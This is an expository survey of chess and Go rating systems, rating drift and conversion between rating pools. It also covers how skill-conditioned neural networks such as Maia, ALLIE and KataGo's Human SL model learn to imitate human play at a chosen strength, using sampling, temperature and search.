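Other papers compare a program with human players based on games played mostly against bots. The chess program in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) had a Lichess blitz rating of 1493 ± 61, higher than 51% of players, after 55 games, about seven of them against people.

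### Drift

A federation can change the meaning of its ratings overnight. On 1 March 2024, every player rated between 1000 and 2000 received a one-time increase, according to FIDE's *New rating regulations come into force* (2024). Chess.com's *FIDE adds rating points to more than 300 000 players* gives the increase as 0.4 × (2000 − rating), and it affected about 350,000 people. It also narrowed the gaps between players. Ratings of 1200 and 1400 became 1520 and 1640, which lowered the stronger player's expected score from 0.76 to 0.67 although neither player's skill had changed. At the start of 2025, Canada's federation made a similar adjustment, giving players two points for each game since 2016, up to a cap. The ratings committee of US Chess then had to consider whether its formula for converting Canadian ratings still worked.

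A gradual change in the skill that a rating represents is hard to detect. If everyone on a site improves by 100 points' worth of skill, their ratings can stay the same, because the expected-score formula uses only the differences between players' ratings. So the stable median rating that Lichess reports is not evidence that a 1500 today plays like a 1500 did ten years ago.

Ben-Moshe and Genesove (2026), in *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*, found signs of this kind of shared improvement in 3.9 million over-the-board classical games. Draws rose from about 24% of games before the pandemic to about 28% after it, while the median rating fell from 1951 to 1928. Stronger players draw more often, so the results now look like those of higher-rated players in the past. By this measure, a player rated 2000 after the pandemic corresponds to one rated 2144 before it, and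 a 1700 to a 1906. The rise was about as large among pairs of players who met in both periods with the same colours, so it does not come from a change in who was playing. Ben-Moshe and Genesove suspect that the cause is the much stronger free engines released in autumn 2020, which players can use to prepare.

They had no record of the moves, and draws are only indirect evidence of skill. If the new engines mainly taught people safer openings, draws would have become more common without players gaining 144 or 206 points in strength. Nor has anyone shown that a similar gain happened on Lichess. If it did, the Maia networks, which learned from games played between 2017 and 2019, would play somewhat worse than today's players with the same ratings.

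### A model as the ruler

Go allows a more direct test of drift, because one analyst measured it from the moves played. Go ranks run from about 30 kyu for beginners up to 1 kyu, and then from 1 dan upwards. OGS computes each player's rank from their rating, using a formula that it can revise. Many of its users believe that its ranks have deflated, meaning that a given rank takes more skill than it used to.

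*Quantifying OGS's rank deflation over time*, a post on the OGS forum, estimates players' ranks from their moves. It uses a network released with KataGo, a strong open-source Go program, that predicts human moves given the player's rank. The method runs this prediction backwards, finding the rank at which the network gives the player's moves the highest probability. The post applies this to a sample of OGS games and reports the results in the ranks of another server, KGS. A section below covers other ways of estimating skill from moves.

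Before OGS adjusted its ranks in 2021, players ranked below about 5 kyu measured as much stronger than their ranks suggested. From 2021 the two scales roughly agreed. In the games from 2024 and 2025, the lower ranks appeared to be getting harder to reach again, although the effect was smaller and the sample covered a shorter period.

The network's estimates are partly independent of OGS, because the network stays the same while the server's ranks change, and it uses moves and ignores results. The estimates also detected the 2021 adjustment, a known change, which is good evidence that they can reveal a real shift in the ranks. The recent drift has not been confirmed against a known change in this way.

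The network's estimates still depend partly on servers' own ranks, because it learned what 10-kyu play looks like from games labelled with those ranks. The estimates can therefore be no steadier than the ranks were when people played the games. If some of the training games came from OGS, part of the server's earlier drift may be built into the network.

Changes in playing style can also distort the estimates. Carlson describes the network as conditioned on era as well as strength, so anyone who uses it to guess a rank has to assume a period. If weak players have learned openings from AI programs, including ones only strong players used to know, a network set to the wrong period might overestimate those players, and the result would look like deflation. The first reply on the forum raised the question of style and asked how many of the apparently misranked players had new or rarely used accounts.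 Comparing the ranks of people who played on both OGS and KGS in the same year would test the estimates without relying on a network.

The size of the drift matters more than its cause when training a model of human play. A model trained on 10-kyu games from one period will be less accurate for 10-kyu players from another, whether OGS made its ranks harder or its players improved.

### One number for many abilities

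Even a precise, current rating from the right pool can fail to predict results between particular players. Suppose that A scores 60% against B, B scores 60% against C, and C scores 60% against A. If they play one another equally often, all three end up with the same rating, and the formula wrongly predicts 50% for every pairing. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found such cycles in games from Lichess and another server, FICS. They were most common in the middle of the rating scale, where most players are, so ratings describe those players least well.

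OGS has evidence that a single rating can still predict results well. It gives each player one overall rating for all board sizes and speeds, and its 2020 analysis compared this with separate ratings. Ratings based only on full-board blitz games predicted that Black would win 49.5% of such games played without a handicap, but Black won 46.2%. When the ratings counted full-board games at every speed, the prediction was 49.6% and the result was 49.2%. Separate ratings are each based on fewer games, so they are probably noisier, and in this test the noise hurt the predictions more than combining speeds did.

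But the test is lenient. OGS mostly pairs players of similar rank, so the predictions were all close to 50%, and even a rating that contained little information about skill could be right on average. A stricter test would use games in which the separate and overall ratings favour different players.

### What a builder can do

Developers can record the site, exact time control and date with every rating, and whether the opponents were people or bots. They can then specify which players a model imitates, for example people rated 1500 in Lichess blitz in 2024.

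They can also drop provisional ratings. Because Lichess's game records do not include the deviation, they have to estimate which ratings are provisional, either by counting the player's earlier games in the same format or by working backwards from the rating change, which the records do include. By the formula above, an even game against an established opponent changes a player's rating by more than about 31 points only if their deviation exceeds 110. Dropping provisional ratings leaves the model with even less data on beginners who quit after a few games.

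Converting ratings between pools requires players who have ratings in both. In *ChessGoals.com Rating Comparisons*, Jensen linked Chess.com and US Chess ratings using a list of thousands of such players, keeping only those who had been active in the previous 45 days and had played more than 25 games. His Lichess figures are weaker evidence because they come from a survey. A Chess.com post, *What Is Your "Gold Standard" Chess Rating?*, notes that the Chess.com rapid and US Chess ratings in his tables tend to be within 100 points of each other for players below 1800.

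A conversion between rating systems can be imprecise even when it is fitted to players with ratings in both. ChessMonitor's *Calculate your ELO based on your or Lichess online ratings* (2023) fitted a straight line to 603 Lichess blitz players with verified FIDE ratings, and the line explained 65% of the variance. ChessMonitor says its predictions should be within 118 points for 95% of players, which is almost certainly too optimistic. Ratings in Ben-Moshe and Genesove's data have a standard deviation of about 266 points. With that spread, a line that explains 65% of the variance leaves errors with a standard deviation of about 157 points, so the 95% range would be roughly ±310. The formula also predates FIDE's 2024 change and is out of date for anyone rated below 2000.

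Fitted lines also reintroduce regression to the mean. If a developer fits one line from Lichess to FIDE ratings and another from FIDE to Lichess, converting a rating 400 points above the Lichess average to FIDE and back gives a rating only 260 points above it. Matching percentiles among players who have both ratings avoids this, because the same table works in both directions.

Percentiles are also the clearest way to report skill to readers who do not know the site. Readers can understand "better than 96% of the people who played Lichess blitz that week" without knowing where the rating scale starts. Percentiles still need a pool and a date, because an influx of beginners raises the percentile of every established player whose skill has not changed, and the top tenth of a tournament federation is much stronger than the top tenth of a free website.

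## Training a model that takes skill as an input

The first method for building players' ratings into a model, in 2020, was to train a separate network for each rating band. Later models use skill conditioning, in which a single network receives the players' ratings along with the position and can imitate players of any skill.

### The training objective

For each position, the network computes a score for every possible move. A function called softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives probabilities that add up to 1. As before, the loss for a recorded move is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave it. With natural logarithms, a move given a probability of 0.62 has a loss of 0.48, and one given 0.01 has a loss of 4.6. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its scores, to lower the average loss,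 called the cross-entropy.

This cost pushes the network towards the proportions in which people choose their moves. In the invented position from earlier, 620 of 1,000 players captured a pawn. If the network gives the capture a probability q, and the other moves count as one for simplicity, the total cost is

−620 log q − 380 log(1 − q)

which is lowest where 620/q = 380/(1 − q), at q = 0.62. Training directly on move-matching accuracy would not have this effect, because every q that made the capture the most probable move would score the same.

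The networks also learn to predict the result of the game. For their model ALLIE, Zhang and colleagues scored a White win as 1, a draw as 0 and a Black win as −1, and penalised the squared difference between prediction and result. The best prediction under a squared penalty is the average result. If White wins half the games from some position, draws 10% and loses 40%, the network should therefore answer 0.1. ALLIE also predicts how long the player will think, so its full cost for one game is

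Σ [ −log p(mᵢ) + (t̂ᵢ − tᵢ)² + (v̂ᵢ − v)² ]

where mᵢ is the i-th move, tᵢ is the number of seconds the person spent on it, v is the result, and the hats mark the network's predictions.

A program that searches ahead needs these predicted results to judge the positions it reaches. Training a network to predict results may also improve its move predictions, since the two tasks share most of the network, but none of the four chess papers discussed here reports a version trained without result prediction. McIlroy-Young and colleagues gave moves and results equal weight when training the Maia networks, while Monroe and colleagues gave results a tenth of the weight for Maia-3. Results are harder to learn from because a game supplies about 70 moves but only one result. When Zhang and colleagues trained ALLIE on half of its games, it began to overfit (to fit the training games at the expense of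 new ones), but only in predicting results.

### A separate network for each band

McIlroy-Young and colleagues trained a separate network, using Leela's design, for each of their nine rating bands. The rating is not an input, so to predict the moves of a 1480-rated player, a user picks the network whose band is closest.

Each network was most accurate near the band it had trained on, while Stockfish and Leela did not show this pattern. The peak was often one band above the training band. The 1100 network did best on players in the 1200 band (50.8%), the 1300 network on the 1400 band (51.8%) and the 1700 network on the 1800 band (52.7%). The 1500 network peaked two bands up, at 1700 (52.2%). The 1900 network peaked on its own band (52.9%), but that was the highest of the nine bands tested.

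Two effects probably push the peaks upward. First, stronger players' moves are somewhat easier to predict, so any network is slightly more accurate on a stronger test group. Second, a network's most probable move is the most popular choice in its band, which tends to be better than the average choice. For example, if 1300-rated players find the right move 40% of the time and spread their mistakes over several other moves, the network predicts the right move, and 1400-rated players will play it more often than 1300-rated players do.

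The 1100 and 1300 networks predicted the same move in 79% of the test positions, and even the 1100 and 1900 networks agreed in 65%. By the expected-score formula, a player rated 1900 should score 99% against one rated 1100. So a large difference in results comes from a minority of the moves, and skill conditioning can help only on those.

Some of the disagreement may have nothing to do with skill, because two networks trained separately on different games would differ somewhat even if the games came from the same rating band. McIlroy-Young and colleagues do not report a comparison of two such networks. Separate networks can also be inconsistent across skill levels. Tang and colleagues show a puzzle in which the 1100 network found a mate in one that the 1700 network missed.

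Training a separate network for each skill level is also wasteful. Each one has to learn how the pieces move and what a fork looks like from its own 12 million games, although most of this is the same at every level.

### One network with an embedding for each band

Tang and colleagues replaced the nine networks with one, Maia-2. It learns an embedding, a list of 128 numbers, for each rating band. Each prediction uses two embeddings, one for the player to move and one for the opponent.

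The first part of Maia-2 is a stack of convolutional layers that takes the board as input, but not the ratings. Each layer recomputes the values on each square from that square and its neighbours. The stack turns the board into feature maps, which are 8×8 grids where each number describes something about one square.

The ratings come in when an attention layer combines these maps. For every map, the layer computes a query and a key, which are both lists of numbers. Multiplying a query by a key gives a score for that pair of maps, softmax turns the scores into weights, and the output is a weighted average of the maps' contents. Tang and colleagues add the skill embeddings to the query:

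Q* = Q + (e_a ⊕ e_o) W*

Here e_a and e_o are the embeddings of the player to move and the opponent, ⊕ joins the two lists end to end, and W* is a grid of learned weights that converts the result to the right length.

In an invented example, one map marks undefended pieces and another marks weak pawns. With a 1200-rated player to move, their scores might be 2 and 0, which softmax turns into weights of 0.88 and 0.12. With a 2000-rated player, the scores might be 1 and 1, so each map would get half the weight. The maps are the same in both cases, but the rating changes their weights.

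To test this design, Tang and colleagues trained a version that joined the embeddings directly to the board features, without the attention layers. Its accuracy was 51.75%, against 52.74% for the full design trained on the same data. They also trained Maia-2 to predict which moves are legal and facts about each move, such as which piece moves and whether it gives check. Leaving out this extra task lowered accuracy to 52.09%.

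Tang and colleagues report that Maia-2, trained on 169 million games, beat the older 2020 networks by almost 2 percentage points, with 53.25% accuracy against 51.39%. But the 51.39% is the 1500 network's average over players of every level, and each 2020 network was meant for players near its own rating band. Using the best of the three older networks they list for each group of players (the 1100 network below 1600, the 1500 network up to 2000 and the 1900 network above) gives an average of 52.43%, which reduces Maia-2's lead to about 0.8 points.

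Comparing Maia-2 with the best older network for each group also changes the paper's estimate that the new design accounts for 73% of the gain and extra data for the rest. The estimate comes from a version of Maia-2 that drew on the same source games as the older networks and scored 52.74%. In this comparison, that version gained only 0.3 of the 0.8 points. Even that 0.3 is not purely the effect of the design, because Maia-2, unlike the older networks, could train on games between players in different skill bands.

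The opponent's rating had a small effect on Maia-2's predictions. Changing only that rating altered the predicted move in at most 6% of positions, compared with up to 22% for the rating of the player to move.

### Ratings on a continuous scale

Tang and colleagues chose bands because, they argue, play does not change linearly with rating and players within a band make similar mistakes. But a 1599-rated player and a 1600-rated player then get separate embeddings, related only through what the network learns from the games. Maia-2 also puts everyone above 2000 into one band, so it cannot distinguish a good club player from a grandmaster.

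Giving every rating its own embedding would be worse, as Zhang and colleagues point out. Few games would be available for each one, and the network would start with no information that 1500 is closer to 1505 than to 2000. They train only two embeddings, a weak one for a rating of 500 and a strong one for 3000, and mix them for every rating in between. For a rating k,

e_k = γ · e_weak + (1 − γ) · e_strong, where γ = (3000 − k) / 2500

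For a 1500-rated player, γ is 1500/2500, or 0.6, so the embedding is 60% weak and 40% strong. If the embeddings had only two numbers each, with (2, −1) for weak and (−3, 4) for strong, the 1500-rated player's would be

(0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (−3), 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 4) = (0, 1)

A 1510-rated player has a γ of 0.596 and the embedding (−0.02, 1.02), almost the same as those of players with nearby ratings. Every game in the training set helps to adjust both embeddings, including games at ratings that few people have.

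The formula puts all the ratings on a straight line, which seems to be what Tang and colleagues wanted to avoid, but it restricts only the input. The later layers can respond to a point on that line in any way that fits the data, so the model can represent a habit that appears at 1200 and disappears by 1800. According to Monroe and colleagues, entering the rating as a plain number would give the same capacity. They kept the embeddings in Maia-3 to leave room for modelling individual styles later. None of these papers compares bands with a continuous scale inside the same network, so the choice may matter less than the attention it receives suggests.

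The formula also accepts ratings outside its range. A rating of 3100 gives γ = −0.04, which extends the line slightly past the strong embedding. Monroe and colleagues avoided this by placing the ends at 0 and 5000, which makes a 1500-rated player 70% weak and 30% strong. A user could then ask for predictions for a 4000-rated player, but they would mean little because no person has such a rating.

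ALLIE differs from the Maia models in a more basic way, because it is a language model that treats a game as a text and each move as a word. Zhang and colleagues started from the parameters of GPT-2, an English-language model from OpenAI, and trained the model to predict the next move. Each sequence begins with the two players' rating embeddings and the time control, followed by the moves in order. The network never receives the board as an input, so it has to infer the position from the moves.

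ALLIE learns the rules of chess the same way. Its vocabulary has 1,968 moves, most of them illegal in any given position, but it gives the illegal ones a total probability of only 0.2%. This rises to 4.1% in positions that were reached by random moves and have the king in check. Such positions are unlike anything in its training games.

### Squares as tokens

A transformer, the kind of network used in ALLIE and most language models, takes its input as a list of units called tokens and uses attention to pass information between them. In ALLIE each move is a token. Monroe and colleagues consider this a poor fit for chess, citing evidence that such networks reconstruct the whole board at every move instead of dividing the work among tokens. In Maia-3 each of the 64 squares is a token, so attention passes information between squares.

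Maia-3's input has 352 numbers for each square. For the current position and each of the seven before it, 12 numbers record which of the 12 kinds of piece, if any, stands on the square, which makes 96. The other 256 are the two players' rating embeddings, at 128 numbers each.

The network also needs information about how the squares relate to one another. Distance is a less reliable guide to this than it is for words in text, because a bishop can move between opposite corners of the board. Monroe and colleagues therefore use the whole position to compute an extra number for each of the 4,096 ordered pairs of squares, and add it to that pair's attention score. In one of their examples, White has a rook on c1. Ordinary attention favours the important pieces, the extra numbers favour squares a rook's move away, and together they pick out a pinned black knight on c5.

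To test this component, they trained small versions of the network with simpler ways of encoding where the squares are. These reached 54.6% and 54.7%, compared with 55.4% for the version with the extra numbers.

Maia-3 chooses a move by scoring pairs of squares, the piece's starting square and its landing square, with an adjustment for pawn promotions. The move-matching results below do not isolate the effect of this scoring method.

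### Results on the same positions

Monroe and colleagues compared the models on Zhang and colleagues' blitz test set. The models ran without search for all the figures below, which have a margin of error of about 0.1 percentage points.

| Model | Parameters | Earlier moves supplied | Move-matching accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia, nearest of nine networks | 92 million in total | Disputed (see below) | 51.6% |
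| Maia-2 | 23 million | None | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 175 billion | Whole game | 53.7% |
| Maia-3, small | 5 million | Seven positions | 55.4% |
| ALLIE | 355 million | Whole game | 55.7% |
| Maia-3, medium | 23 million | Seven positions | 56.6% |
| Maia-3, large | 79 million | Seven positions | 57.1% |

Zhang and colleagues included GPT-3.5, a general-purpose language model, for context. They gave it the game as text and asked for the next move. Their sample prompt names the players as Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen, rated 2900 and 2800, so unlike the other models, GPT-3.5 was not imitating players of a particular skill. It still predicted people's moves better than Maia or Maia-2.

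The test puts both of those models at a disadvantage. Maia has no network for players outside the 1100 to 1900 bands, so the 1900 network has to be used for a 2500-rated player. Maia-2 was trained only on rapid games, and Tang and colleagues report that an 1800-rated rapid player is significantly weaker than an 1800-rated blitz player. Given a blitz rating, Maia-2 would therefore predict weaker play than it should.

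Maia's parameter count also looks doubtful. Tang and colleagues count 10.3 million for each of the nine networks, but McIlroy-Young and colleagues describe a body of 12 convolutional layers with 64 channels each. With the usual 3×3 filters, that body has 12 × 64 × 64 × 9, or about 440,000, parameters. Unless the output layers are extraordinarily large, the nine networks together have far fewer than 92 million parameters, and Maia-2 may not be the smaller system.

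### Why earlier moves help

In theory, the best move in chess depends only on where the pieces stand, apart from a few rules about castling, repetition and en passant captures. Tang and colleagues left earlier positions out of Maia-2's input for this reason, and because doing so reduced the computation needed for training and let the model work on puzzles that have no history. They acknowledged that people's choices may depend on earlier moves, but considered the effect small.

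Giving a model the preceding positions noticeably improves its accuracy. In a test with the smallest Maia-3, accuracy rose from 54.0% with only the current position to 55.4% with the previous seven as well. McIlroy-Young and colleagues reported a gain of about 3 percentage points from giving Maia the previous 12 half-moves. However, Monroe and colleagues list Maia as a model without history, and the 2020 Maia paper is inconsistent, since one of its captions describes the basic version as having none. If Maia ran without history in the comparison above, its 51.6% may be too low, but any loss was probably modest because the figure is close to what the Maia networks scored in 2020.

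Move history helps because it distinguishes players who reached the same position in different ways. Suppose that half of the 1,000 players in the invented position have just had a pawn captured, and 450 of them recapture. The other 500 reached the position through quiet moves, and of these 170 make the same capture and 250 retreat the bishop. Without history, the best prediction is the capture, which is right for 620 players. With history, the model can predict the capture for the first group and the retreat for the second, which is right for 450 + 250 = 700. Its accuracy rises from 62% to 70% on the same 1,000 moves.

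Monroe and colleagues suggest that earlier moves also carry information about the player, such as plans and weaknesses. This fits the finding that the gain from history was largest at low ratings and shrank steadily as ratings rose. But giving the network 31 earlier positions instead of seven made no difference, and a longer record should have helped more if history mainly let the network estimate the player's skill. Much of the benefit may come from simpler information, such as an obvious recapture or a plan started two moves ago. Weak players may also focus more on their opponent's last move.

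### What the gains since 2020 suggest

The largest Maia-3 scored 5.1 points higher than Maia-2. The smallest Maia-3 without history scored 54.0%, which is 2.0 points above Maia-2 and presumably reflects its design and its training on blitz games. Supplying earlier positions added 1.4 points, and making the network 16 times larger added 1.7. These shares could change if the steps were taken in another order, since Monroe and colleagues tested history only on the smallest network.

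Increasing model size alone brings diminishing gains. A version of ALLIE with about a third of its parameters lost 1.2 points, while one with roughly twice as many gained only 0.3. One trained on half the games lost 1.0 point. Zhang and colleagues attributed the diminishing gains to the supply of games, but the smallest Maia-3 came within 0.3 points of ALLIE with one seventieth of the parameters. Maia-3 could draw on games from a longer period, which could explain part of its result. The comparison still shows that ALLIE's design was partly responsible for the limit.

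Most of the recent improvement is in predicting strong players. Monroe and colleagues found that Maia-3 beat earlier models without search by up to 5 percentage points at very high ratings. At low and intermediate ratings, accuracy seems to level off at around 50%. They argue that weak players' moves are simple to model but inconsistent, so a better network has little left to learn, whereas strong players are more consistent but the reasons for their moves are harder to learn. In line with this, making the network larger improved predictions several times more for strong players than for weak ones.

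However, some of the remaining error may not come from inconsistency. Monroe and colleagues also cite work in which further training on one person's games improved predictions of that person's moves. Some of what looks like randomness at a given rating is therefore a stable difference between people, which a model that receives only a rating cannot capture. The time left on the clock is another missing input. The levelling off shows that the model's current inputs have little more information to give about weak players' moves, but not that those players are unpredictable.

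Accuracy can also miss progress, because it counts only the top move. Perplexity, which is e raised to the average cross-entropy, measures the probability given to the move the person played. Maia-2 lowered it to 4.07, from 4.67 for the best older network. The reciprocal of perplexity is the geometric mean of those probabilities, so the typical probability of the recorded move rose from 21% to 25%. This matters more than a slightly better top choice for a program that draws its moves from the probabilities.

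### Conditioning on rank and period in Go

Programs imitated human Go players long before chess researchers built Maia. In the forum post *KataGo v1.15.x*, KataGo's developer says that the programs Crazy Stone and Zen had networks trained on human games before DeepMind's AlphaGo existed, and that these networks played at a good amateur level without search. Players needed different networks or programs for different levels, but KataGo's Human SL network, released in July 2024 and used in the OGS rank estimates above, covers them all. SL stands for supervised learning, here another name for behavioural cloning.

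A user chooses a profile, from 20 kyu to 9 dan. According to KataGo's documentation, Black and White can have different ranks, but predictions become unreliable when their ranks differ by more than nine, because few such games exist. KataGo's *Extra Networks* adds that the network can predict play in handicap games, in which the weaker player starts with extra stones.

Unlike the four chess models, the Go network also takes a period as an input. Each amateur rank comes in two versions, one with modern openings and one with the openings of 2016, before AlphaZero. Professional profiles run from 1800 to 2023. As an example, the developer notes that the network's predictions of when professionals will invade a corner early at the 3-3 point change sharply across 2017 and 2018, when new programs were transforming opening play. A model without the period as an input would average the two styles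 and predict a frequency that was wrong for both.

KataGo's release notes, *New Human-like Play and Analysis*, illustrate the effect of rank with a partly trained version of the model. At 20 kyu, the model's most likely move simply follows the opponent's last stone. At 1 dan, the model favours moves that make or spoil good local shape. At 9 dan, it plays at a specific weak point, which KataGo's own analysis confirms is one of the best moves.

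Recent moves matter in Go too, and the documentation advises users to supply them when imitating people. In *Is KataGo HumanSL All You Need for Imitating Human Players' Moves*, Hsueh and Ikeda (2024) adjusted the network's probabilities according to each move's distance from the previous one, and report that its play became more humanlike. They also used this distance to measure humanlikeness, alongside move matching and likelihood, so some of the improvement may follow directly from the adjustment.

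Faults in the game records affect the network. Old records differ in whether they include passes, which end a game of Go, so at some weak ranks the network may pass before the position is finished. Its predictions of the result contain errors caused by players with the wrong rank, and also reflect that people may resign or play recklessly after a setback. KataGo's normal network gives a better estimate of who is ahead.

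The release notes compare the network's raw predictions to a top player's "first instinct with no reading". Reading means working out sequences of moves in advance. This works well for imitating weaker players, who read less. Strong players often reject their first instinct after reading, so the network predicts their moves less well, and from the middle to high dan ranks it starts to play worse than they do. Maia-3's gains at high chess ratings suggest that a better network can learn some of this skill without searching.

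## From predicted moves to an opponent of the right strength

A policy that predicts moves well can still be a badly matched opponent, because the program must choose one move each turn from the policy's probabilities. The way it chooses can change its strength by hundreds of rating points, even when the predictions stay the same.

### Always playing the most probable move

The Maia networks normally use top-move play, in which the program always plays the move with the highest probability. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tell users to turn off search, and note that the networks then repeat the same move whenever a position recurs. For this reason, the Maia accounts on Lichess use opening books (stored lists of opening moves).

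A network that always plays its top predicted move can be stronger than the people it learned from. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues compare playing Maia 1100 to playing a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes average out.

Suppose that in some position 60% of 1100-rated players find the sound move and 10% play each of four blunders. A network that has learned these figures exactly and plays the most likely move will always play the sound one. In a game with ten such positions, a typical 1100-rated player will blunder in four of them on average, and the program in none.

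The alternative is sampling, or drawing a move at random according to the probabilities. The program then blunders 40% of the time, as the players do, but it matches their moves less often than top-move play does. The program and a player both choose the sound move with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and they choose the same blunder with probability 4 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.04, so sampling matches the player 40% of the time. Top-move play matches 60% of the time, but it gives an 1100-rated player no chance.

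Top-move play doesn't remove every mistake, because sometimes the most popular move is a bad one. Anderson and colleagues show a position with a tempting but wrong pawn move that the Maia networks predict up to a level of about 1500. A program that uses one of the weaker networks will play that move every time. Because it repeats the popular mistakes and never makes unusual ones, a student who discovers one of its mistakes can win the same way again and again.

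*ChessArena* puts Maia 1100 at about 1600 on real chess platforms, 500 points above its label. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, used the Lichess ratings of three Maia accounts to compare the networks with the players they imitate. The weaker networks outplayed those players, but from one network to the next, strength rose much less than the rating of the players imitated. The 1900 network was clearly weaker than a 1950-rated player at every speed except bullet, where people have little time to calculate. The Maia networks are therefore too strong at the bottom and too weak at the top, and cover a narrower range of strength than their labels suggest.

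### One bad move in a hundred

Sampling gives the right number of mistakes if the probabilities are right. For strong players, small errors in the probabilities are enough to spoil the result. Suppose a network gives a total of 1% to moves that an expert would never play. The chance that it plays at least one of them in a 40-move game is

1 − 0.99^40 = 0.33

If each of these moves loses a game that would otherwise be even, the program's expected score falls from 0.50 to 0.33, a drop of about 120 rating points. Move-matching accuracy would hardly reflect the problem, because a move with a probability of 1% is almost never the network's top choice.

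*Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026), a benchmark for language models that play xiangqi (Chinese chess), gives the general formula. If a model errs with probability ε_t on its t-th move, its chance of playing H moves without an error is roughly the product of (1 − ε_t) over those moves. The paper adds that errors are not independent. If they concentrate in a few difficult games, more games will be error-free than the formula predicts, so the 33% is probably somewhat high.

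The extra probability on bad moves probably falls on natural-looking moves that strong players reject after calculating. A network that predicts in a single pass may miss the detail that makes such a move fail. The same probabilities do little harm when the network models weak players, who often miss the detail too.

A program that plays whole games has to choose moves in positions that its own earlier moves created, and these may differ from the positions it was trained on. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) describes this problem, called covariate shift, for networks that imitate a search engine. The training games came from an engine that searched, so a weaker network playing without search reaches a different mix of positions. Similarly, a network trained on experts' games has seen few positions that follow a move no expert would play. Its predictions there are less reliable, which makes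 another strange move more likely.

How much this matters for human-like programs is uncertain. *Modeling the Centaur* paired Maia with Leela against Stockfish and picked at random between their two recommendations on each move, which took Maia into unusual positions. Most of the human biases the researchers looked for still appeared. For example, Maia chose captures and checks more often than Leela did. But it did not avoid backward moves more than Leela did, although people tend to overlook them. The researchers compared Maia with Leela, not with Maia's own play in ordinary positions, so the test can't measure how much human likeness Maia lost.

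Dziwniel and Lu avoided drift by sampling moves from their models in positions that people had reached, and scored the moves with Stockfish. The model that takes the clock as an input lost, on average, within a few centipawns of what people lost at every level of time pressure. The model without the clock was too weak when players had plenty of time and too strong when they had little, a problem that the next section discusses. Sampling from a good policy can thus reproduce the average size of people's mistakes in positions that people reach, but it could still fail for the strongest players or in positions that the program reaches through its own moves.

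### Temperature

Developers can set play anywhere between sampling and top-move play with a number called the temperature. To apply a temperature τ, the program raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the policy unchanged. Lower temperatures favour the likelier moves, and as τ approaches 0 the result becomes top-move play. The table shows the effect on the position with one sound move and four blunders.

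| Temperature | Sound move | Four blunders together | Chance of matching the player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 (top-move play) | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 10% | 55% |
| 0.75 | 73% | 27% | 47% |
| 1 (sampling) | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| 1.5 | 45% | 55% | 33% |

A developer could adjust the temperature until the program wins half its games against people of a given rating, but this also changes which mistakes the program makes. If 55% of players fall into a trap and 45% avoid it, a temperature of 0.5 raises the program's chance of falling into it to 60%. At low temperature, the program makes common mistakes more often and unusual ones less often, so it could score like a player of that rating while making different mistakes.

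In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one that built ALLIE, tested how far a low temperature can raise a model's play above the level of the players in its training data. They trained three transformers on Lichess games from 2023, between players rated at most 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The networks read each game as text, one character at a time, and received neither the board nor the ratings. Each network played 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, at temperatures from 0.001 to 1.5. At 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 played at a rating of roughly 1450 to 1500. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform the best players in its training data.

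They also proved that, under simplifying assumptions, plain sampling cannot produce this result. Suppose every player is equally likely to have supplied the move in any position, and the network has learned the resulting mixture perfectly. The average quality of a sampled move is then the mean of the players' average move qualities, which cannot exceed the best player's average.

A program that always plays the move its model rates most likely can be stronger than the players it learned from. In an invented example, player A always finds the best move in endgames but picks at random among ten moves, including the best one, in middlegames, and player B does the reverse. A model that weights both players equally gives the best move in an endgame a probability of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, and the same is true in a middlegame. The program therefore always plays the best move, although each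 player chooses at random in one of the two phases.

To find out where the improvement came from, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues examined 100 games that the weakest network had played at temperature 0.001. For each of its moves, they drew 100 alternatives at temperature 1 and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each. The low temperature raised this chance by an average of 2.15 percentage points a move. Most of the gain came from large improvements in a small share of positions, which is consistent with the network avoiding occasional blunders. It was still a modest player, matching Stockfish's first choice 30% of the time, up from 23% at temperature 1.

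Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that the 1500 network failed to exceed its players because those players' choices were less varied, which left less variation for averaging to remove. As evidence, they report that moves in common positions vary less as the rating limit rises. They could measure this only in positions that occurred more than 100 times, so it is weak evidence about middlegames. The pattern would also fit a simpler explanation, that networks without the board as input reach their limit near 1500 regardless of whose games they are trained on.

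The ratings are less certain than the effect of temperature. The researchers rated the Stockfish levels by having them play Maia bots on Lichess rather than people. Their networks also lost any game in which they failed five times to produce a legal move. But these problems apply at every temperature, so the finding that the same network did better at a lower temperature is fairly safe. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) later named this effect skill denoising in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, and distinguished it from skill selection and skill generalization, two other ways a model can outperform its sources.

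Developers can also adjust strength by setting the network to a different rating from the opponent's. If a program set to 1100 plays like a 1250, setting it to 950 might bring it closer to 1100. But *UniMaia* reports that when the requested rating is far below the range in its training games, which contain no players below 600, its policy partly returns to stronger play. This is probably because the system is built on a network from the Leela project, which did not learn from weak players.

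### Search that stays close to human play

Temperature only rescales the probabilities a network already gives. If the network's most probable move loses a piece, a lower temperature makes the program play it more often. The program has to look ahead to detect the loss.

Jacob and colleagues did this with Monte Carlo tree search, the method that AlphaZero uses. The program runs a series of simulated lines, called playouts, that start from the current position. At each position in a playout, it follows the move with the highest value of

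Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Here P is the move's probability under the human policy, n is the number of playouts that have already tried the move, and N is the sum of n over all moves in that position. Q is the average predicted result of the playouts that went through the move. When a playout reaches a new position, the network predicts the result from there, and the program includes the prediction in the averages of all the moves that led to it. After the last playout, the program picks a move at random, with probability proportional to n.

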